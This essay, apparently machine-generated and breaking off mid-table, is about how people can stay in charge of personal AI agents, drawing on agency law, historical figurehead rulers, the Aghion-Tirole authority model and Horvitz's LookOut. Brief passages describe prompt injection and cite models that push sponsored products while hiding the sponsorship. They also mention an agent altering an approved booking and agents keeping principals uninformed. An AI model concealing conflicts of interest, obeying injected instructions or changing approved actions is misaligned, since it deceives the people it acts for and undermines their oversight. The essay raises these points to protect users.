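# Keeping people in charge of their personal AI agents

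## What it means to stay in charge of an AI agent

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person across that person's accounts, money and messages. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about flights, it can book the flight and move a dentist's appointment that clashes with it. Such agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September, and six weeks later more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, polled 2,026 American adults in October, and 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. That figure looks high, and some respondents were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots.

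Meta has much larger plans for these products. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed in a one-page essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that everyone should have a superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability, to help them pursue whatever they value. He added detail in *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, in which each person has an agent that works day and night on their health, finances, career, home and relationships, and billions of people get a free version. Zuckerberg argues that because people disagree about what a good life is, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. He thinks it safer to give everyone their own, so that the many agents check one another, and he wants each agent to share its user's goals rather than Meta's.

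The argument only works if people direct their agents, and it is not obvious how anyone can direct a system that knows far more than they do about the task. Zuckerberg answers that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people used and scrutinised these agents, that would show the agents served their users' interests. But people can trust an agent even when they have no way to judge its work.

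### Principals, agents and delegation

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers, brokers and talent agents. Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarise the American version in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. A principal indicates that an agent shall act for them, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. When the agent acts within its authority, the principal bears the consequences, including those of the agent's mistakes. The principal of an AI agent is the person it acts for and takes instructions from. Cheong and colleagues argue that today's AI systems do not qualify as agents in the legal sense, so "agent" has only its everyday meaning here.

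*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, and clarity about roles, boundaries and intent. Users of older software had little to transfer, because they chose every operation themselves. With an AI agent, Cheong and colleagues observe, the human specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. For example, an agent asked to move an afternoon's meetings around a 3 pm appointment decides whom to write to, what to tell them and which new times to offer. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the main difference is that earlier automation had a fixed menu of actions, while an AI agent has to interpret vague instructions and so has more discretion.

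A personal agent also keeps working after its first task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes a coding agent that completes one job for a developer from an always-present assistant that acts under a standing mandate. A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that sets out what an agent may do, up to what limit and until when. The principal grants it once, and the agent may make decisions under it for months.

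### Three parts of agency

"Agency" also means a person's ability to direct their own life, and from here on the word has that meaning. This ability has three parts: having the last word, understanding what the decision is about, and being able to decide without the agent. Even in an ordinary decision, a person can have one of these without the others.

Suppose a woman starts a job and has to choose a fund for her workplace pension. Her agent reads the documents, compares twelve funds, recommends Fund G and asks whether to go ahead. She taps yes. She had the last word, since she could have stopped it by saying no. But she doesn't know that Fund G charges 1% a year while a similar fund charges 0.2%. If she pays in $300 a month for 35 years, and the investments grow by 5% a year before charges, she ends up with about $274,000 instead of about $326,000. Fund G may be worth the difference, but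 she didn't know there was one, so we can't infer from her approval what she would have chosen had she known.

Suppose the agent now explains the charges, the risks and the funds it ruled out, and she chooses Fund G on that basis. She has made the final decision and understands it, but she may not be able to decide without the agent. That becomes important if she suspects the agent of favouring Fund G, because she would then need to find the list of funds, compare the charges and make a tolerable choice herself. Years of good explanations might have taught her how to do this, or they might have taught her to rely on the agent to explain.

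A person can also give up decisions while keeping the knowledge and skill to make them. A retired actuary who could pick a fund in an afternoon may tell her agent to switch funds whenever it sees fit. She no longer has the final say on each switch, but she can still cancel the arrangement. That difference matters because nobody could approve everything a busy agent does. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a position paper on persistent personal agents, holds that people have agency if they can choose and change their own goals, decide what to hand over, and steer the agent differently when their situation changes. By that standard, the actuary is fully in charge even if she never sees a switch. The standard is reasonable, but it depends on understanding more than it first appears to, because she has to notice that circumstances have changed before she can redirect the agent.

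Research on users supports keeping the parts separate. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) starts from the premise that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself give a person control over the action that follows. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI system should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the system should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. In the pension case, the woman who taps yes has formal authority, the right to make the decision, but whoever or whatever picked Fund G has real authority, actual control over what happens.

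### The other parties behind one agent

An AI agent's choice has several sources, so it is less clear who picked a fund than it would be with a human adviser. Cheong and colleagues list the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds software and standing instructions that the user never sees, the providers of the tools and data it uses, and the user who types the request. Outsiders can also influence the choice. A seller would have to persuade or bribe a human broker, but an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working, and the agent may obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

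Human agents have long had conflicts of interest. An estate agent, for example, may steer a client towards the house that pays the higher commission. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. Personal agents are acquiring similar incentives. Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions its agent handles, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Much depends on the terms, which Meta has yet to set. Charging every seller the same rate would give it a reason to want more buying but little reason to prefer one shop. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the consumer advocate Lindsay Owens says that shoppers who use Walmart's own agent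 fill baskets almost 40% larger than those of other shoppers. At most, this suggests that the agent increases spending, because people who open a shopping assistant may already have intended to buy more.

Unlike a human agent, an AI agent has no money, licence or reputation to lose if it cheats, and the person it acts for may have to pay. Douglas Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that if someone gives an agent their card and it overspends, the card issuer will argue that the cardholder authorised the spending. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* reports that Wells Fargo, an American bank, now makes customers who give an agent their login solely responsible for whatever it does. But when SEON asked who should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction by an agent, 65% of the 885 people who had an opinion named the company behind the agent, and 14% named themselves.

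An agent's speed also makes it hard to supervise. A human assistant sends a few dozen messages a day, and the boss can ask about any of them. OpenAI's agent, Dots, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. If an agent takes 400 small steps in a day, its principal would need an hour and forty minutes to check each one for fifteen seconds, which is too brief to catch much. Meta's executives conceded at Muse's launch that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. In practice, the principal of a fast agent has to set rules in advance, check a sample afterwards, or trust it.

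### The designs, and two tests for them

Several kinds of design are meant to keep a principal in charge, and some are much older than computers.

- A reserved decision is one that the agent may prepare but that only the principal may make.
- Tiered authority lets an agent act freely on small matters, makes it ask on larger ones and bars it from others.
- A spending limit caps the money that an agent can commit, usually as one term of a mandate.
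- An approval prompt is a request that the principal accept or refuse one action before the agent takes it.
- Revocation withdraws an agent's authority so that it, and anything it has started, stops acting.
- Open disagreement has the agent state its objection plainly and leave the decision with the principal.
- Teaching has the agent build up the principal's own skill, so that they could manage without it.

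Most of these protect the last word. Open disagreement works mainly on understanding, and only teaching aims directly at the ability to decide alone.

A design that works today may not keep working, for two main reasons. One is the capability gap, which is how far the agent exceeds its principal in knowledge, speed and judgement on the task at hand. A lasting design must still do its job when that gap is very wide. An approval prompt asks the pension saver to judge Fund G, but if the agent knows vastly more than she does, she will simply follow its advice, and the prompt will add little but delay. A rule that no single fund may hold more than a tenth of her savings works better because it doesn't depend on what she knows about funds. But a very capable agent could follow the rule and still defeat its purpose by choosing ten funds that all own the same shares.

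The words "on the task at hand" matter because the agent may know far more than she does about charges and tax but less about whether she wants to retire early to look after her father. But her goals can't be cleanly separated from the means of reaching them. How much risk to take, for example, is partly a technical question, but the right answer also depends on how she would feel about losing a third of her savings at fifty.

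The other reason is competitive pressure, the advantage that people or firms gain by dropping a check that others keep. The question is whether people will keep a design once those who give it up start to win. Suppose two people want to rent the same flat. One has told his agent to sign for anything suitable under a certain rent. The other has reserved that decision for herself, and she is in a meeting until noon. The flat goes at half past ten, and next time she will probably let her agent sign. Her design put her at a disadvantage only because her rival did without it. If the law gave every applicant a day to reply, she could have kept it without that disadvantage. The pressure varies a lot between tasks. The pension saver doesn't lose her place when someone else chooses a fund faster, so she can take her time.

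Zuckerberg's essay contains two good illustrations of how competition can push people to give up control, although he uses the first for another purpose. He asks the reader to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would be unfair, and then that everyone has one, which he thinks would make justice fairer and more efficient than it is today. But even if everyone's lawyer is equally good, a client who insists on reading each filing before it goes out will be slower than one who doesn't. In the second, Zuckerberg argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any AI company that refuses to let its system direct a substantial amount of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He proposes giving self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive while people direct the significant majority of the total. How much is enough would depend on how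 much rival companies hand over to their systems.

A rule can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a rule that the agent must keep explaining until its principal can pass a quiz on the subject would work across a fairly wide capability gap, but someone looking for a flat would drop it within a week.

### The case for judging by results

Some people think these worries focus on the wrong thing. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, asked Muse to clear out his old emails, and it pointed out that some shirts he had bought were now on sale for less. He used wording it suggested to get $54.11 back from the shop, and told NEPM that he "never would have thought of it". Muse also cancelled one of his subscriptions and negotiated another down, which saves him about $500 a year. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur whom CBS News interviewed, accepts that his agents see sensitive family matters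 because they help him meet his goals faster, though he still gives them strict instructions and monitors what they do. *Avatar Intelligence* presents the research version of this view, in which progress depends on reducing the effort users need to get good outcomes. Its proposed index weighs the value an agent delivers against its running costs and the burden of human oversight, although the paper also calls for preserving the user's control over goals and delegation.

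There is a serious argument that people can stay in charge while handing over decisions they don't understand. An airline passenger is no less free for leaving the flying to a pilot. Handing over a decision is itself a choice, and someone who spends no evenings on her pension has more time to direct towards what she cares about. Requiring people to understand their agent's decisions also favours those who already do, while people who are ill, overworked or bad with figures may have the most to gain from an agent that just does the job well.

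The argument is strongest where the principal can see the result. Lindsey could check that the refund had arrived. The pension saver will wait 35 years, and even then she will see only what she got, not what another fund would have paid. When the principal can't judge whether a result is good, that job falls by default to a company with a stake in the answer. Licensing authorities and accident investigators do it for the airline passenger. Cheong and colleagues argue that the equivalent safeguards for human agents do not carry over to AI agents, because liability cannot deter an AI agent and its failures are hard to trace to any one company.

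So far, people also seem reluctant to give up control. Zeta, a company with an interest in AI shopping, surveyed 2,000 American adults who already use AI to help them shop. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* reports that 92% were confident in the AI's recommendations, but only 9% would let it buy holiday gifts within a budget without reviewing each one. Half would allow it if they approved each purchase, and 40% would rather complete the purchase themselves. Doubts about the quality of the recommendations can't explain much of this reluctance. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, similarly found that students' regrets were about actions they had not authorised rather than incorrect output.

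These are early answers from people new to the technology, and familiarity could change them. In SEON's poll, 65% of Baby Boomers, 34% of Millennials and 47% of Generation Z disliked the idea of an agent using their card, so younger generations were not consistently more comfortable with it.

Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also wanted to keep some activities because they valued doing them for their own sake. Zuckerberg seems to feel the same way. His agent plans the weekend's recipes and orders the ingredients, but he and his daughter still do the baking.

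## Rulers in name only: kings, absent owners and captured executives

Like the pension saver who taps yes to Fund G, kings, presidents and company owners have often kept the right to decide while someone else made the decisions. Such a person is a figurehead principal, who keeps formal authority but has lost real authority. In each of the four histories below, control passed to someone else in a different way, and in most of them nobody had to seize it.

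### Kings and their ministers

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until the pope deposed the last of them, Childeric III, in the early 750s. Einhard writes in *The Life of Charlemagne* that by then the family had long held nothing but the title. Childeric sat on the throne with flowing hair and a long beard and received ambassadors, but he gave them answers that others had suggested or imposed on him. He owned one country house with a small income, and he travelled by ox cart. His chief officer, the mayor of the palace, governed the kingdom and decided how much money the king should have.

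Einhard gives no date for the change, but his account suggests that the decisive step may have been the office of mayor becoming hereditary. The people were supposed to choose the mayor from among men of high birth and great wealth, but by Childeric's time the post had passed from father to son twice. Its holder, Pepin, went on to become king himself with the pope's backing. Once the office belonged to one family, a king could not replace a mayor he disliked, and a king who lived on the mayor's allowance lacked the resources to fight him. Einhard is not a neutral witness, because Charlemagne, Pepin's son, had looked after Einhard since childhood, and it suited the new dynasty to portray the kings it replaced as idlers. But the last Merovingians can't have been very powerful if Pepin could remove them so easily.

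British monarchs also lost the power to govern, though they kept more than Childeric did. *The English Constitution*, which Bagehot wrote in the 1860s, explains that earlier kings had bought much of the majority in Parliament with jobs and favours, which made them a party to any deal about who governed. They lost control when ministers came to owe their places to the House of Commons instead. According to Bagehot, the monarch kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He imagined a king telling a minister that the decision was the minister's and would have the king's full support, then explaining why it was a bad one. He thought a sensible king would want no other rights, because a minister who had heard a good warning might go ahead but would worry about it.

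These rights are worth little to a monarch who learns of decisions too late. Bagehot therefore insisted that the monarch must learn of every great act "while it is still possible that it may not be done". Queen Victoria had set out what this meant in a memorandum about Lord Palmerston, her foreign secretary. He was to tell her clearly what he proposed, so that she knew what she was approving. He was not to alter a measure once she had approved it, and she would consider doing so grounds for dismissal. She also expected to see the foreign despatches in good time, and his drafts early enough to study them before they had to go out. Most of these rules would also suit an AI agent. For example, an agent that gets approval for one hotel and then books another breaks the rule against alterations.

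The future George V took Bagehot's list of three rights seriously enough to copy it out in 1894, while studying the book with a Cambridge professor, according to Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*. But the influence these rights gave a monarch depended on what he knew. Bagehot's ideal king has reigned for so long that he can remind a minister how a similar policy failed fourteen years earlier. Victoria's husband, Prince Albert, was very able but could not control Palmerston, who remembered a generation of statesmen who had died before Albert was born.

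### The president's sickroom

US President Woodrow Wilson had a massive stroke on 2 October 1919. His doctor announced that he was very sick and needed absolute rest, and he remained incapacitated for the rest of his term, about eighteen months, according to Brandeis University's *The last days of Woodrow Wilson*. At the time, doctors treated strokes by shielding patients from stress and bad news, and Klein points out in an article for the History website that this treatment was incompatible with a president's job. Wilson's wife, Edith, wrote in her memoir that the neurologist Francis Dercum had compared bringing the president a new problem to turning a knife in an open wound. Dercum suggested that she let only the most important matters reach him, according to Deseret News' *This week in history President Wilson suffers a stroke*.

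She later claimed that she had decided only which matters were important and when to present them to her husband. Potus Geeks' *Mrs. Wilson Takes Charge* quotes her calling the timing a "very important decision". Deseret News describes her handling some matters herself and calls the arrangement a coup, while *The end of the Wilson administration* calls the idea that she ran the presidency a myth. On the latter account, she read state papers to her husband and wrote his instructions in the margins, and she and his doctor largely determined whom he saw and for how long.

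The disagreement matters more for her reputation than for the question of who was in control. Even on the kinder account, Wilson could decide only the matters that reached him, and he had no way to know which ones hadn't. An AI agent that sorts mail has a role like hers. If 120 messages arrive in a day and the agent shows its principal eight, the principal can answer those eight as she likes, but the agent has still decided what happens to the other 112.

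The Miller Center's *Edith Wilson* places the decisive step before any choice about which papers reached the president. She insisted that her husband must not resign because she believed that losing office would kill him, and everything else followed from that. Her insistence seems decisive to me only in combination with her control over who could see him, because a president who is ill but sees several people a day can still find out what is going on.

 

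Four days after the stroke, Secretary of State Robert Lansing called the cabinet together without the president's approval. According to Conner, in *How Woodrow Wilson's Hidden Illness Left America with no President*, this had never happened before. Lansing had tried to work around the restricted access to Wilson, but Wilson still had the power to dismiss him. He forced Lansing out the following February and gave the unapproved meetings as a reason.

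### Shareholders and the proxy form

Shareholders own a company together and elect the directors who run it. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) examined who chose the directors in practice at the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. Managers with almost no stake controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's combined wealth. Owners with half the shares or more controlled only 11% of the companies, with 6% of the wealth. Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and admitted that some of the rest were careful guesses, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern probably holds. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, the largest shareholder owned 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest owned 2.7% between them.

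Managers kept control through the proxy, a form that handed a shareholder's vote to a committee. Before each election, a shareholder could sign one, do nothing, or attend the meeting and cast a vote too small to matter. The managers picked the committee, and the committee elected the directors, so managers could in effect choose their own successors. Shareholders kept all their legal rights, but they signed away their votes every year because the alternatives were more trouble than they were worth. Means compared them to a rubber stamp.

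Some shareholders did win. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's system for collecting proxy votes. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the shareholders at his own considerable expense. Stewart had the whole board behind him and sought the support of 16,000 employees who owned shares, and during the fight the company declared a 50% stock dividend. Rockefeller won with 59% of all the votes, but Means wondered whether a less rich and famous man could have done it with the same stake. Revolts elsewhere needed serious mismanagement, as at the Childs restaurant chain, where shareholders removed managers whom critics accused of trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

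### Why the expert gets to decide

The German sociologist Max Weber expected something like this wherever trained officials served an untrained master. Quillette's *Inevitable clash of politicians and bureaucrats* (2019) explains that Weber's bureaucracy is a strict hierarchy of professionals, usually led by a politician who never trained as an official and knows less than they do. In a 1918 passage printed in Harper's *Weber* (2009), Weber argues that officials also try to widen their advantage in knowledge by keeping what they know and intend secret, far beyond the areas where there is a good professional reason for secrecy. He says they resist parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge itself, for example through formal inquiries, because a badly informed parliament has little power over them.

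Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned the point about knowledge into a mathematical model. Their agent is a human subordinate, such as a manager reporting to a board. The principal has to choose one of several projects, or none, and the projects all look alike until somebody investigates them. Some are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. There are three possible outcomes:

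- With probability E, the principal is informed. She picks the project she likes best and gains B.
- With probability (1−E)e, only the agent is informed. He proposes the project he likes best and she accepts it, because on average it is worth αB to her and doing nothing is worth zero. The number α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match.
- With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

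The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1−E)e, even though the principal could overrule him every time. The principal's expected gain, before the cost of investigating, is EB + (1−E)eαB. The numbers below are illustrations with B set to 1.

| | E | e | α | Agent decides | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subordinate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% of the time | 0.70 |
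| Very capable agent, close match | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% of the time | 0.91 |
| The same agent after interests diverge | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90% of the time | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the principal makes one decision in twenty and is better off than when she made twelve. She also saves the effort of investigating. Anyone who cares only about results should prefer that row, which is the strongest argument for becoming a figurehead. The gain of 0.91 excludes anything she might lose by not deciding for herself, which some people mind a great deal and others hardly at all.

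In the model, she also has a reason to stop checking. When she investigates successfully, she gains B instead of the eαB she would have expected from leaving the matter to the agent, so a small increase in E is worth (1−αe)B per unit. That comes to 0.75 with the ordinary subordinate and about 0.10 with the very capable agent. With so little to gain, a busy person reasonably stops investigating. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates or little time also approves proposals with less scrutiny. Both overload and urgency affect the owner of an agent that takes hundreds of steps a day.

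The bottom row shows what happens if the company behind the agent starts to favour sellers who pay it, and α falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The principal's gain drops to 0.50, well below what she got from the ordinary subordinate. She would now benefit from investigating more, but she doesn't know that α has fallen. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that she and the agent prefer the same project, so she will catch a mismatch only when both of them are informed and they disagree, which happens in about 2.4% of decisions. If she makes ten important decisions a year, she will wait about four years on average for the first sign.

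The agent may also have a reason to keep her uninformed. Aghion and Tirole model when a subordinate would volunteer information that helps his boss investigate. If she becomes informed, she picks her own favourite option, which gives him a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his. If she stays uninformed, he gets his own favourite whenever he is informed, which has probability e. He therefore helps her only when β is greater than e. A subordinate who is informed 95% of the time will keep quiet unless her choice gives him more than 95% of the benefit he would get from his own. Weber attributed officials' secrecy to a lust for power, but in this model an ordinary difference in preferences is enough to cause it.

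An uninformed principal isn't always helpless, though. The result that she accepts whatever the agent proposes assumes that his favourite project never harms her. Aghion and Tirole describe a variation in which one project would lose her money and the agent can prove what each project is worth. She can then use her formal authority to refuse approval until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project, but she still can't tell which of the remaining projects is best.

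### Keeping real power, and what a user can copy

The principals who kept some control usually had a source of information that their agents did not manage. Victoria wanted the foreign despatches themselves as well as Palmerston's account of them, and Weber wanted parliament to hold its own inquiries. A person with an AI agent can do the same with little effort. Her bank and pension provider can send statements and alerts straight to her phone, and she can look through the unsorted mailbox once a week. This works however capable the agent is, because she needs no expertise to see that $900 has left her account. It helps much less with judging quality, such as whether another fund would have served her better.

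Rival advisers help more with quality. Wilson had one gatekeeper, but the user can consult a second agent from another provider for very little money. To get a useful second opinion on Fund G, she would give the second agent the same list of funds and facts about her life, without telling it what the first agent had recommended. If it chooses the fund that charges 0.2%, she knows to ask about charges, and she can put each agent's argument to the other. She can notice that her advisers disagree without knowing anything about funds. In the bottom row of the table, a second adviser who let her find her own best option half the time would raise her gain from 0.50 to about 0.74.

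That figure holds only if the second adviser is honest and she can tell when it is right. Two agents trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and agents from two companies that both earn fees from sellers may have the same bias. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested favoured sponsored products, so agreement between two of them would be weak evidence. When the agents disagree, she is like Weber's untrained minister facing two experts, and she may side with the more persuasive one. She can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by asking for evidence she can check herself, such as the page where the fund publishes its charges. She should also choose the second agent herself, because letting the first agent pick its own reviewer and write the briefing would recreate the managers' proxy committee.

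Getting a second opinion remains fairly practical under competitive pressure, because another agent can give one in seconds. The delay comes when the agents disagree and a person has to decide. The woman who lost the flat while she was in a meeting could have had many agents check the lease by half past ten, but if they had disagreed, she would still have had to leave the meeting or lose the flat.

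Control of appointments made a large difference in these histories. The Merovingian kings lost it when the office of mayor of the palace became hereditary, and shareholders lost it to the proxy committee. Users have real control over which company's agent they use, but the company decides when to replace the model inside it. Someone who carefully tested an agent and picked it in the spring may have a different one by autumn, with the same name and the same access to her accounts. She could reasonably ask for notice of such changes and a chance to test the new version on past decisions before it makes new ones.

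Rockefeller needed the votes of thousands of strangers to dismiss Stewart, whereas she can cancel her agent alone. The trouble of leaving could still stop her, particularly if the agent holds the only good record of her passwords, contacts and half-finished negotiations, much as Stewart held the proxy machinery. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can reverse him afterwards at some cost. She will overrule him only when the loss is bigger than that cost, so she puts up with every smaller one. Suppose moving to another agent would take her a weekend, which she values at $300. When she has $5,000 in her pension, the extra 0.8% that Fund G charges costs her $40 a year, which is too little to give up a weekend for, but over 35 years it comes to about $52,000.

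An AI agent differs from a courtier or a manager in some ways that help its user. In Aghion and Tirole's model, one of the main reasons for a boss to leave a subordinate alone is that too much checking discourages him from investigating at all. There is no obvious reason to expect this of software, so a user can check her agent as much as she has time for. An AI agent may also have no ambition, but an aide without ambition can still end up in control. Edith Wilson apparently wanted only to keep her husband alive when she decided which matters reached him after his stroke.

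Other differences are less favourable. When British monarchs lost power, it went to ministers who had to defend themselves in the House of Commons and could lose their jobs there. Most people would call that an improvement, and even the monarch could accept it. When a user stops directing her agent, the power goes to a company she didn't elect and can't question, or to nobody in particular.

The agent also remembers more than she does. Bagehot's king grew stronger over a long reign because he gained experience while ministers came and went. But an agent can keep a record of every message and purchase, and a person gains no experience of decisions she no longer makes. She does have longer experience of her own life, as the king did of government. She remembers that she went freelance fourteen years ago and hated it, and an agent she started using last spring has no record of that unless she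 tells it.

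## When to act and when to ask: Microsoft's LookOut and the levels of automation

An agent that isn't sure what its principal wants can act on its best guess, ask, or do nothing. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out a rule for choosing among the three. In a mixed-initiative design, person and machine can each start, take over or hand back a task. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program he and his colleagues at Microsoft had added to Outlook, the company's email and calendar software.

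LookOut analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could correct and save. If the probability was low, it did nothing. In between, it asked the user. When it couldn't work out the day or time, it showed a wider stretch of the calendar, such as the whole week. Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler, so its questions disappeared if the user didn't answer them.

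When LookOut made a mistake, the user only had to close a window. The same rule works for agents that send messages and spend money, but their mistakes can do more harm, so they need to be more certain before acting without asking.

### When acting beats waiting

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If A stands for acting and G for the user having the goal, u(A,notG) is the utility of acting when the user doesn't have that goal. The values below are illustrations, because Horvitz gives none.

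| | User wants the calendar (G) | User doesn't (notG) |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it (A) | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut waits (notA) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the user wants the calendar, waiting scores 0.4, because they can still open it themselves. Let p be the probability that the user wants the calendar.

- The expected utility of acting is p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,notG).
- The expected utility of waiting is p × u(notA,G) + (1 − p) × u(notA,notG).

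If the user has the goal, acting is better than waiting by u(A,G) − u(notA,G), which is 0.6 here. If not, acting is worse by u(notA,notG) − u(A,notG), which is 0.9. The two options are equally good when p × 0.6 = (1 − p) × 0.9. Solving the general version for p gives the threshold:

p* = [u(notA,notG) − u(A,notG)] / {[u(notA,notG) − u(A,notG)] + [u(A,G) − u(notA,G)]}

The threshold for acting is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a wanted one. Here it is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so LookOut should open the calendar when it is more than 60% sure the user wants it to.

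Now suppose a modern agent reads an invitation and accepts it, committing the user to a dinner they wanted to avoid. If u(A,notG) falls to −3, the loss rises to 3.9 and p* is 3.9/4.5, or about 0.87. Horvitz's utilities run from 0 to 1, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so adding 3 to every utility and dividing by 4 puts them back on his scale and leaves p* at 0.87.

The threshold also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is worse for someone who is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which lowers it.

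### Asking first

Asking is usually a little worse than doing the right thing straight away and much better than doing the wrong thing. Suppose it scores 0.9 if the user has the goal and 0.8 if not. Asking then scores higher than waiting once p passes 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), about 17%, and acting scores higher than asking once p passes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), about 89%, so the agent should ask between those two figures. At 60%, where acting and waiting both score 0.6, asking scores 0.86. If an unwanted action scores −3, the agent should ask from 17% to 97%.

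Competition can eliminate the band of probabilities in which asking is the best option. The woman who lost the flat was in a meeting until noon, so asking her would have been worth little more than doing nothing. With the numbers in the table, the band disappears once delay pushes the value of asking someone who has the goal below about 0.47, and the agent should then either sign or do nothing. Asking keeps much more of its value where nobody is competing, as with the pension.

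LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. This kind of control is useful even when the agent is much more capable than the user, because a person needs no expertise to know how much an unwanted dinner would annoy them. But the probability still comes from the agent. If an agent assigns a 98% probability when it is right only 80% of the time, it will act in cases where it should have asked, however carefully the user chose the thresholds. The user can check for this by counting how many of the actions the agent was 98% sure she wanted turned out to be ones she regretted, which should be about one in fifty.

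Many people will never change these settings, so the company's defaults will determine how often their agents ask. A company that earns a fee on each purchase has a reason to set a low threshold for buying without asking.

### Ten levels of automation

The idea of degrees between manual and automatic is older than LookOut. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described ten levels of automation. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, they wanted to counter the prevailing notion that a system was either automated or not. In the version printed by the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests many ways to do the task at level 2. In the version engineers usually quote, the computer carries out its suggestion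 if the human approves at level 5, allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, and acts first and reports afterwards at level 7. At level 10 it ignores the human. LookOut moved along this scale from one email to the next, with its questions near level 5 and its automatic calendar near level 7.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) took up the question of which of a system's functions designers should automate, and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, each of which can have its own level of automation. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

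The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects to the single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He thinks designers should aim for high levels of both. Separating the functions shows how this could work. An agent can compare forty hotels overnight and read every cancellation policy, and the traveller can still choose among the best three and book one herself. But the agent has already made part of the decision by picking those three, much as Edith Wilson did when she chose which papers her husband saw. The traveller has much more control if she sets the criteria beforehand and can look through the other thirty-seven.

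The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), why the human's share of an automated job can be harder than it sounds. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches loses the skill needed to take over, and the job demands the most skill when the machine fails. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

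Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". She proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when that is less efficient. A regulator could impose this remedy on every power station, but people who compete through personal agents would have a reason to give it up.

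A pension's owner usually has more time to react when something goes wrong than Bainbridge's operators did. But they had often run the plant by hand before the computers arrived, whereas she may never have chosen a fund. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might require the greatest investment in training operators. But few people would study pensions to supervise an agent that had made no obvious mistake in ten years.

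### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. To illustrate them, they imagine asking the same agent at each level for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work | Suggests searches and summarises on request |
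| Collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks and can take over at any time | Does its share alongside the user |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback but can't take over | Runs the project and asks which areas to explore further |
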